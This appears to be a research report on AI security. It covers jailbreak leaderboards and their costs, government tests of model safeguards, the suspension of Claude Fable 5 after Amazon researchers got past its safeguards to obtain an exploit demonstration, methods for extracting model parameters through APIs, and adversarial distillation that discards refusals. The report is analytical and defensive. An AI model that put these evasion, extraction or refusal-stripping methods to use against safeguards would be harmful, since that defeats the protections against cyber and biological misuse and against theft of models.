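GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers. An answer counted only if it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful content on a checklist. The grader did not check whether the content was accurate.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-chosen attacks |
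|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than about $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than about $14,000 | 0 |

These counts include every jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain. The expert's jailbreaks worked in three or more domains more often than the random ones did. But the expert mostly found more jailbreaks in the same weak domains. Expert-chosen attacks tended to do well where random attacks did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the domains of the two weaker models.

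The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, including Grok, probably because all four services blocked at least 80 percent of biological requests before the model began to answer, even without a jailbreak. Grok and Gemini blocked no cyberattack requests at that stage, so both developers apparently had a working filter that they had not extended to every dangerous subject. Fable 5's service blocked every request in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's service let through nearly all the chemical requests, yet none of the attacks reliably got harmful answers, so other safeguards must have worked.

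The zeros for biology are less reassuring than they look because of the grader's mistakes. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers and found that the grader had missed 24 percent of the real successes overall and 33 percent in biology. If it missed a third of successes evenly across biological jailbreaks, even one that always worked would score about 67 percent, below the 75 percent threshold. The errors were clearly not that even, since the expert's attacks produced ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, an earlier model. The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI have better support because staff read 100 randomly chosen answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both earlier models, and found no successful jailbreaks.

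### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

The $58 and $278 in the table are simple averages: what FAR.AI spent on the random search of a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply that the search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 63 jailbreaks may be variations on a few ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend before finding the first one:

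cost = price per query × queries per attack × attacks tried before one succeeds × correction for near-duplicates.

In this estimate, the attacker tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests the remaining attacks on 103 queries, enough to distinguish fairly reliably between success rates of 85 and 75 percent. The correction raises the estimated cost if the successful attacks resemble each other. The estimated cost of a universal jailbreak is between $102 (chemical) and $206 (cyber) for Grok 4.5, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology.

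Some of FAR.AI's publicity is less careful. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok in cyber at $24, which is apparently a simple average. By the other method, though, cyber is Grok's most expensive domain apart from biology. The post also describes $58 as enough for an attack that works in every domain, which the technical report contradicts.

If no attack succeeds, the estimated cost is infinite, so FAR.AI calculates a lower bound instead. If a share *q* of all possible random attacks would work, the chance that 1,000 of them all fail is (1 − *q*)^1000, which drops below 5 percent once *q* exceeds about 0.3 percent. After 1,000 failures, FAR.AI can therefore be 95 percent confident that no more than three in a thousand attacks work, so an attacker would need at least 333 attempts on average. FAR.AI estimates that 333 attempts would cost $14,200.

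This is good evidence that an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit could not break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol cheaply by trying combinations at random. It does not show which of the two is harder to break. The bound is the same for both, and for Grok in biology, because it depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried, not on how well the model resisted. If FAR.AI had run 10,000 attacks without success, the bound would have been about ten times higher.

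The bound is also an average, so a lucky attacker can spend less. If three in a thousand attacks work, an attacker has a 26 percent chance of finding one among the first hundred, for less than a third of the average cost. More importantly, an attacker can use other methods. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers and co-written by a researcher behind the leaderboard's findings, reports that someone has found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's result covers only combinations of its 67 techniques, so this jailbreak does not contradict it.

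The dollar figures cover model fees but not the work of building the toolkit or the cost of replacing banned accounts, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an outsider would pay. UK AISI's measure, the hours an expert needs, includes skilled labour but is harder to repeat on every new model.

### The Minimal Standard and newer models

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the 67 techniques reliably produces usable help with the five kinds of harm. FAR.AI chose this threshold because developers can reach it with publicly described defences already in use. It recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering inputs and outputs independently, training the model to prioritise the developer's instructions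 over the user's, and testing combinations of jailbreaks instead of single ones.

The standard works better for identifying weak models than for certifying strong ones, and FAR.AI presents it that way. A model that fails is open to attacks that its competitors can stop, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, to techniques outside the pool of 67, or in subjects that FAR.AI did not test. Governments could require models to meet the standard before buying them, but developers would then have an incentive to train against those techniques in particular. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

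New versions are not always harder to jailbreak. Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but in the other four domains it had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had none, and neither did their successors.

F5's rankings cover newer models but use a different test. In August, F5 (2026) reported that Fable 5 had entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which broadly agrees with FAR.AI's results. F5 has since placed Grok 4.7 third with 93.3 points, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 93.1. This suggests that xAI, Grok's developer, has improved its safeguards considerably. But GPT-5.4 also scores 93 on F5's scale and came last on 0DIN's, so a high F5 score does not establish that Grok 4.7 would now withstand FAR.AI's attacks.

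### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models depend on which safeguards it leaves on. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI tested the model's safeguards alongside those of GPT-5.5, three versions of Claude Opus, and two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

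GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI sent it, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing working exploits, without giving a malicious reason for them. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

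None of 31 public agent-hijacking attacks worked against GLM-5.2. It also withstood more rounds of automated attack than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the American models. DeepSeek's models did much worse in CAISI's tests in 2025.

For these tests, CAISI ran the American models with the same filters that the public gets, and ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters. This is realistic for someone who downloads GLM-5.2, but it compares a complete product with a bare model. CAISI warns that the developers' own services might give different results. It switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for its capability tests, and also for its preliminary tests of Kimi K3. In the capability tests, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent on exploit development and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, but the public might not be able to use all of GPT-5.5's ability.

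Z.ai had published no results on safeguards or hijacking to compare with CAISI's, but the two disagree on capability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on its own software test. CAISI keeps that test private, along with its tests of hijacking and safeguards. This stops developers from training on the questions, but it also prevents Z.ai or anyone else from checking the results.

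Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) independently tested DeepSeek's safeguards in *Security Stress Test*. They found that attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked without changes.

These scores give only a minimum estimate of how easy an open-weight model is to misuse, because anyone with the weights can remove its refusals. According to The Decoder, UK AISI warns that the growing cyber abilities of such models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

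### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a single jailbreak led the US government to restrict a model. A month later, FAR.AI ranked that model among the two strongest. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

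Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on both models on June 12, citing national security. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

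Anthropic complied but disagreed, calling the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. It also argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt the release of new models, according to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). This argument is strong if any jailbreak is grounds for an export ban, since testers have found some way past nearly every model's safeguards. It is weaker if the government was reacting to this model's skill at cyberattacks, which few other models shared.

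Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work.

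Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of letting a harmful one through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

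It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. As a result, Fable 5 now flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to Opus 4.8. On June 26 the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

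Outside researchers took narrow jailbreaks more seriously. AI Frontiers calls this jailbreak "alleged" but argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields can still be dangerous. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic added the new classifier, so its results do not show how the June 9 version would have performed.

### A scale for severity

Anthropic blames part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria, of which two describe what an attacker gains and two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real-world harm. The last column below applies the criteria to Amazon's jailbreak, using what Anthropic has published.

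| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes users far beyond existing tools, including weaker models | Low, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
| Breadth | One technique works for many distinct offensive tasks | Probably low: it found several vulnerabilities but produced only one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little skill and few tries | Unclear: Anthropic does not give the number of attempts or the skill required |
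| Discoverability | The technique is widely known or easy to find | Probably low in June: the finders were researchers, and Anthropic's account omits the prompts |

The case for a low overall rating depends mostly on capability gain, where the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but an attacker could have used the technique on harder targets where weaker models fail. Anthropic responds that the technique did not unlock the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Testers could check this by using the jailbreak on a set of vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. An outside tester's results would be more convincing, because a developer whose product is off the market has a strong interest in a low score.

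A capability-gain score also goes out of date. As weaker models improve, the same jailbreak adds less to what an attacker can already do, even if the developer never fixes it. Discoverability usually increases over time, since a secret technique can suddenly become public.

Anthropic did not explain in its June proposal how to combine the four scores. Suppose each runs from 0 to 3, and a jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain and 3 for everything else. Adding the scores gives 9 out of 12, a high total for a jailbreak that gains the attacker nothing, while multiplying them gives 0. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to begin deploying protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also opened a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and promised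 the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards.

The jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look worse than Amazon's on at least two of the criteria. Each worked on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain, and many of their components came from public forums and code repositories. Both models were commercially available when FAR.AI tested them. But FAR.AI did not measure whether the answers were accurate or went beyond what an attacker could get from existing tools, so its results can't be used to score capability gain.

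## Recovering parameters through the API

Parameter extraction, the calculation of a model's weights from its answers, requires only an ordinary account. Researchers have used it to copy one layer from each of two commercial language models for about $16 in query fees.

### Solving for the weights of a small model

The idea of recovering a model's parameters through its API is older than chatbots. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied services from companies such as Amazon and Google that let customers train a model and query it over the internet. The services returned a confidence value, such as 73 percent, with each prediction, and an attacker can turn these values into equations whose unknowns are the model's parameters.

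The simplest case is logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum *s* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

Anyone who knows *p* can calculate the sum *s*, because *s* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and that their weights, *a* and *b*, and the constant *c* are unknown. An attacker sends the model three made-up applications.

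| *x* | *y* | Probability returned | Sum *s* | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 | *c* = −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 | *a* + *b* + *c* = 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0 | *a* + 2*b* + *c* = 0 |

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives *b* = −1, and the second then gives *a* = 3. The attacker now has the lender's model and can score any number of applications for free.

A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to recover them, however much data the owner trained the model on. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy their yes-or-no test models, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tried. At Google's prices this would have cost less than 10 cents. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's live service. Copying one that recognised handwritten digits took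 650 queries and 70 seconds.

Hiding the confidence values slows the attack but does not stop it. When the service returned only yes or no, an older method still worked but needed about 2,050 queries on average instead of 41. Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations are not linear, so the attacker has to search for weights that fit the answers. For a small network with 2,225 weights, 11,125 queries, or five per weight, were enough to make a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9 percent of the time.

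Later researchers extracted somewhat deeper networks, starting from the input layer. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), none of their methods works on large language models. Language models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't change an input very slightly and watch the effect. They also contain kinds of layer that the older methods can't handle, and they are orders of magnitude larger than the networks extracted earlier. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind and universities, therefore started with the last layer.

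### How the last layer gives away a model's width

Before choosing each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector, a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is called the model's width. The last layer multiplies this vector by a table of weights, *W*, to give every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

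The vocabulary has many more entries than the hidden vector. LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. All 32,000 logits depend on those 4,096 numbers, which severely limits the combinations of logits that can occur.

A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens has the same property. If its hidden numbers are *u* and *v*, its last layer could calculate the four logits as *u*, *v*, *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*.

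| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, −1 |
| Second | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| Third | 2, −1 | 2, −1, 1, 3 |

An attacker who sees only the logits can notice that the third set equals the second minus the first. Every further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two sets, because only two hidden numbers change from prompt to prompt. More generally, the logit vectors of a model with *h* hidden numbers all lie in an *h*-dimensional space.

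Nobody could spot this by eye in thousands of prompts with thousands of logits each, so the attacker stacks the logit vectors into a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. For the toy model they are 6.71, 3.87 and 0. Only two are nonzero, so the width is 2. With a real model, rounding errors leave tiny values in place of the zeros, so the attacker looks for the largest proportional drop from one value to the next.

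Carlini and colleagues first tried this on six open models whose widths are public. For five of them, including the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which has a width of 8,192, the result was off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, they got 757 instead of 768. At the precision they used, the model's hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions, so the attack had found the width that the model effectively used.

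### Why the weights come out scrambled

The same calculation also yields the weights of the last layer, but in a scrambled form. If someone doubled *u* in the toy model for every prompt and halved every weight that multiplies it, the logits would not change. More generally, take any *h*-by-*h* table of numbers *G* that has an inverse. A model with weights *WG* and hidden vectors *G*⁻¹*g* gives the same logits as one with weights *W* and hidden vectors *g*:

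(*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*g*) = *Wg*.

An attacker who sees only the logits can't tell the two models apart. The attack therefore recovers *WG* without revealing *G*, and Carlini and colleagues prove that for standard language models nobody can recover *W* exactly from the logits. For LLaMA 7B, *G* would contain about 17 million unknown numbers, compared with 131 million weights in the layer.

### From probabilities back to logits

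No commercial API that the team knew of returned logits, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens. It also had a logit bias setting, which let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens by up to 100 before the model picked a token. Customers could use the probabilities to judge how confident the model was, and the bias to stop it from using certain words.

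Softmax shifts all the logits for a prompt by the same amount when it turns them into log-probabilities, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The logit bias lets an attacker measure this difference for tokens outside the top five. If an attacker adds 20 to the logit of an unlikely token, and the token then appears 3 below the top one, its real logit is 23 below. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives every logit relative to the top one. The attack doesn't need the common shift, which remains unknown.

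Removing the log-probabilities would not prevent the attack. If the API still accepts a logit bias, an attacker can find how much bias each token needs to become the model's choice, which gives the same differences between logits. This takes more queries. The best such method in the paper needed 3.7 queries per logit, whereas one query revealed four logits when log-probabilities were available.

### The attack on five OpenAI models

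Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models available in January 2024, the only commercial models for which they could get advance permission.

| Model | Width | Query cost of finding the width | Error in the extracted weights | Query cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not extracted | $12 (estimate) |
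| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not extracted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not extracted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The team extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage. It did not extract the layer from the other three models, to keep their weights secure, so nobody has shown what the full attack on them would cost. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, cites the $2,000 estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo, but the estimate for the 1106 version was four times as high.

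The extraction from ada and babbage was accurate, with a reported error below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for randomly chosen weights for the open models. To measure the error, the team had to compare its results with the true weights and work out the best *G*. A real attacker, without the true weights, would be left with the scrambled version.

Recovering the width costs less than extracting the layer because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than *h* tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. The dollar figures for both cover only the API fees. Extracting the layer took up to 20 million queries for ada and would have taken up to 400 million for gpt-3.5-turbo. A developer that limits or monitors queries might notice that many, although Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often get around such monitoring. The researchers checked their results with OpenAI and then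 deleted the data.

### A second team's estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

At about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness and published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from another version of the model (0125) for less than $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

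The researchers nevertheless guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted answers would have been enough to make the width look that much larger. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so the researchers thought it likely that gpt-3.5-turbo used about as many for each token.

The argument from powers of two is weak, because OpenAI confirmed a width of 1,536 for babbage-002 and two of the four LLaMA models have widths that are not powers of two. The measurement itself supports an upper limit of about 4,650 on the width, and the figure of 7 billion parameters is a guess based on a guessed width.

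Finlayson and colleagues also thought the weakness did more good than harm, and they recommended no change to APIs. Retraining a model changes the space its outputs lie in, so customers could use the method to check whether a provider had replaced or altered the model without telling them.

### How APIs changed

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The surest fix is to remove the bias setting, since neither Carlini's team nor Finlayson's knew how to recover full outputs without it, but customers would lose a useful feature. A milder fix is to reject requests that use the bias and log-probabilities together, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this kind of extra cost. They objected that once someone has mapped the space of a model's outputs, recovering each new output takes far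 fewer queries, and that the map could be shared.

By July 2026, major models no longer accepted the specific queries used in the 2024 attack, according to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, reveal even less. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces this restriction back to o1-preview, the first of those models. A third-party developer's notes, *openai chat completions*, say that the reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 also reject the bias setting. OpenAI's official reference, *Create chat completion*, says only that support for settings can vary, particularly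 for newer reasoning models.

None of these pages gives protecting the weights as the reason. But if the notes are right, the 2024 attack cannot be run on those models, because it requires at least the bias.

A developer that wants to keep offering probabilities can add noise to the logits. If the noise changes with each query, an attacker can repeat a prompt and average out the noise. In tests by Boyle and colleagues, this protection began to fail after about 40 repeats. They therefore generate the noise from a secret key and the hidden vector, so the same prompt always gets the same noise. Some other schemes failed outright, including multiplying the logits by random factors, which badly damaged the answers of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, without hiding its width. Their preferred defence compresses or stretches the logits without changing their order, then adds the keyed noise. It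 resisted every attack they tried, and the quality of the answers stayed high.

Adding noise to a model's logits can protect its weights without hiding its width. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added increasing amounts of independent noise to the logits of a toy model with a width of 64. The error in the extracted weights grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack still recovered the exact width when the noise was as large as the logits.

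Developers can test these defences more precisely than they can test safeguards against misuse. They know the model's true width and weights, so they can run the attack on their own API and measure exactly how much it recovers, without a grader to judge the answers.

### What newer attacks recover

Where an API still returns log-probabilities, a single call can reveal the number format of a model's logits. Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed this in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, using 20 log-probabilities from one call. A 16-bit format can represent far fewer values than a 32-bit one. Softmax shifts all the logits by the same unknown amount, so the team searched for a shift that would move the log-probabilities back to values the format being tested allows. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. The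 method reveals this detail of how the companies run their models but does not recover any weights.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the scrambling. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which puts all hidden vectors on a sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. An attacker who works out its exact shape can narrow the unknown *G* down to a rotation, which roughly halves the number of unknowns.

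Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did this for a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. For larger models, the cost of the queries grows slightly faster than the cube of the width. They estimated it at about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The time needed for the calculation grows with the sixth power of the width. Extrapolating from small cases on 64 processors, they estimated that it would take thousands of years for a 70-billion-parameter model. They treat that number as a rough intuition, but it would have to be too high by a factor of thousands for the attack to be practical.

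The paper also reports that OpenAI was by then the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. (The result for Gemini 2.0 suggests that Google had offered them too, at least for a time.)

*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) describes an attack that needs no probabilities. It uses only the bias setting and the tokens the model outputs, and it exploits the way computers round numbers. A calculator that keeps three digits can distinguish 9.98 from 9.99, but it rounds both 10.01 and 10.02 to 10.0. In computers, rounding becomes coarser in the same way at each power of two. An attacker can choose biases that push two tokens' scores close to one of these thresholds, then tell from the token the model outputs whether rounding erased a tiny difference between them. This reveals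 how large the original scores were, and so recovers the common shift that the 2024 attack could not determine.

Chen and Gong tested this on servers they controlled, using three widely used serving programs: vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. With the small open model Qwen3-0.6B, they recovered the exact logits of two tokens for all 128 test prompts on each program, in about 119 calls per prompt. They also extracted the complete last layer of TinyStories-260K, a tiny model with a vocabulary of 512 and a width of 64, to within a few parts per million, though it was still scrambled by an unknown *G*. Recovering that layer, which has fewer than 33,000 weights, took about 14,300 token choices per prompt, or roughly 1.4 million for 96 prompts.

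The attack would be harder on a busy commercial service. It requires the model to always pick the highest-scoring token and to produce exactly the same scores, or logits, when the attacker repeats a prompt. But when the researchers changed how many requests the computer processed together, the last digits of the logits changed, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs of logits came out differently. A provider can also close the leak with little extra computation by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias. In controlled tests, this removed every difference the attack relies on.

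### Why the attack stops at the last layer

To go one layer deeper, an attacker would have to work back from the hidden vectors to the weights that produced them. The last layer only multiplies and adds, so linear algebra can recover its weights up to the scrambling. The earlier layers also apply non-linear functions, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method past these.

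Khilar argues that a cleverer method would not help, because different inner weights can produce identical outputs. In one toy model, the inputs used only 8 of the 64 available directions. In one inner table, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights acted only on the unused directions, so Khilar could alter them without affecting any output. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other out also left the outputs unchanged, so no number of queries could reveal either change.

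This is a good argument that nobody can recover a developer's exact weights through an API. It is a weaker argument that the model is safe from theft, because a thief could use any other weights that gave the same answers. The share of unrecoverable weights is also large because the toy inputs used so few directions, and Khilar leaves open what would hold for realistic models. In practice, the inner layers are protected because no published method can find even an equivalent set of weights for a model with billions of them.

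### What one layer is worth

The last layer makes up about 2 percent of the weights of LLaMA 7B and 0.4 percent of those of the 65-billion-parameter version. A thief cannot run it without the rest of the model. The width may be more useful to a competitor, who can use it to roughly estimate the model's total size and therefore what it costs to run. Models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token can be several times larger than this estimate.

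Stealing the last layer might also help with other attacks, although the strongest example does not depend on it. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that log-probabilities alone reveal the hidden vector up to a linear transformation, and uses this to reconstruct prompts that the user was not meant to see. A developer that wants to keep its prompts confidential therefore has a reason to restrict log-probabilities, even if it is not concerned about theft of the last layer.

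Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. They presented the attack as proof that stealing precise information about a commercial language model is possible. Later work has found new leaks in the same layer but has not reached the layers beneath it.

Attackers may know more than researchers have published. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* appeared four years after the team first discovered its method in 2020, according to the team's post of the same title. RAND's experts gave the most capable states about an even chance of getting closer to a model's weights by extraction, but there isn't enough public evidence to confirm that or rule it out. On the published evidence, an attacker who wants a working model would do much better to train one on the original's answers or steal the full weights file.

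## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. An attacker distils someone else's model without permission, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls adversarial distillation. The attacker recovers none of the teacher's weights, but gets a different model, with its own weights, that behaves somewhat like the teacher.

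### From prompts to a student model

The attacker chooses prompts that exercise the wanted ability, such as programming or data analysis, sends them to the teacher in bulk, and then filters the answers. *Compress-Distill*, a study of distillation from two open-weight teachers, collected about 283,000 correct worked solutions from each. Filtering is easiest in mathematics and programming, where software can check the results. An attacker can also throw out every refusal, so that the student learns the teacher's skills without learning to refuse harmful requests.

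Training then adjusts the student's weights until the teacher's answers become probable. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the student tries to minimise

loss = −[ln *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + ln *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + ln *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)],

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the prompt and the tokens before it. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. The teacher's weights appear nowhere in the formula. The student can have a different size and architecture, and a great many settings of its weights would fit the same answers about equally well.

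Finally, the attacker tests the student on new questions, and compares its score with the teacher's and with its own score before training.

A teacher model can also grade answers instead of supplying ones to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward, so the method needs tasks and a grader. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria for reinforcement learning.

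Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The final answer to a hard problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model little about how to solve other problems. The reasoning contains every step, including the dead ends and self-corrections, as Becker (2026) points out in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*. Most developers therefore show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

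### Copying BERT with random words

An early experiment showed that an attacker can copy a model while knowing little about its training. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) trained versions of BERT, a language model whose weights Google had published, for four tasks. They then acted as attackers who could only send queries to these versions. Some queries were random strings of words and others came from Wikipedia. For tasks with two-part inputs, they used simple rules to make the parts share words. They then trained fresh copies of the public BERT on the answers.

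| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original's score | Copy trained on random words | Copy trained on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no from a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | Training failed | 66.8 |

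The first copy is close to the original. The last is poor, since always giving the more common answer would score 62.1. Using 50 times as many queries, for $516, raised its score to 72.7.

The copies resembled the originals mainly on the kind of question that people would ask. When the team gave the passage-reading models new strings of random words, the copy's answers scored only 50.5 out of 100 for agreement with the original's, even though the copy had trained on strings of the same kind. The attackers also had a large head start. The victim and the copy both began as the same public model, so the attackers copied only the last and cheapest part of the training. Distillers today can also start from an open-weight model, but the abilities they want to copy cost far more to develop.

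Withholding probabilities makes parameter extraction much harder, but it did almost nothing to prevent the copying of abilities here. When the service returned only its chosen label, the Wikipedia copies lost between 0.1 and 0.8 points.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

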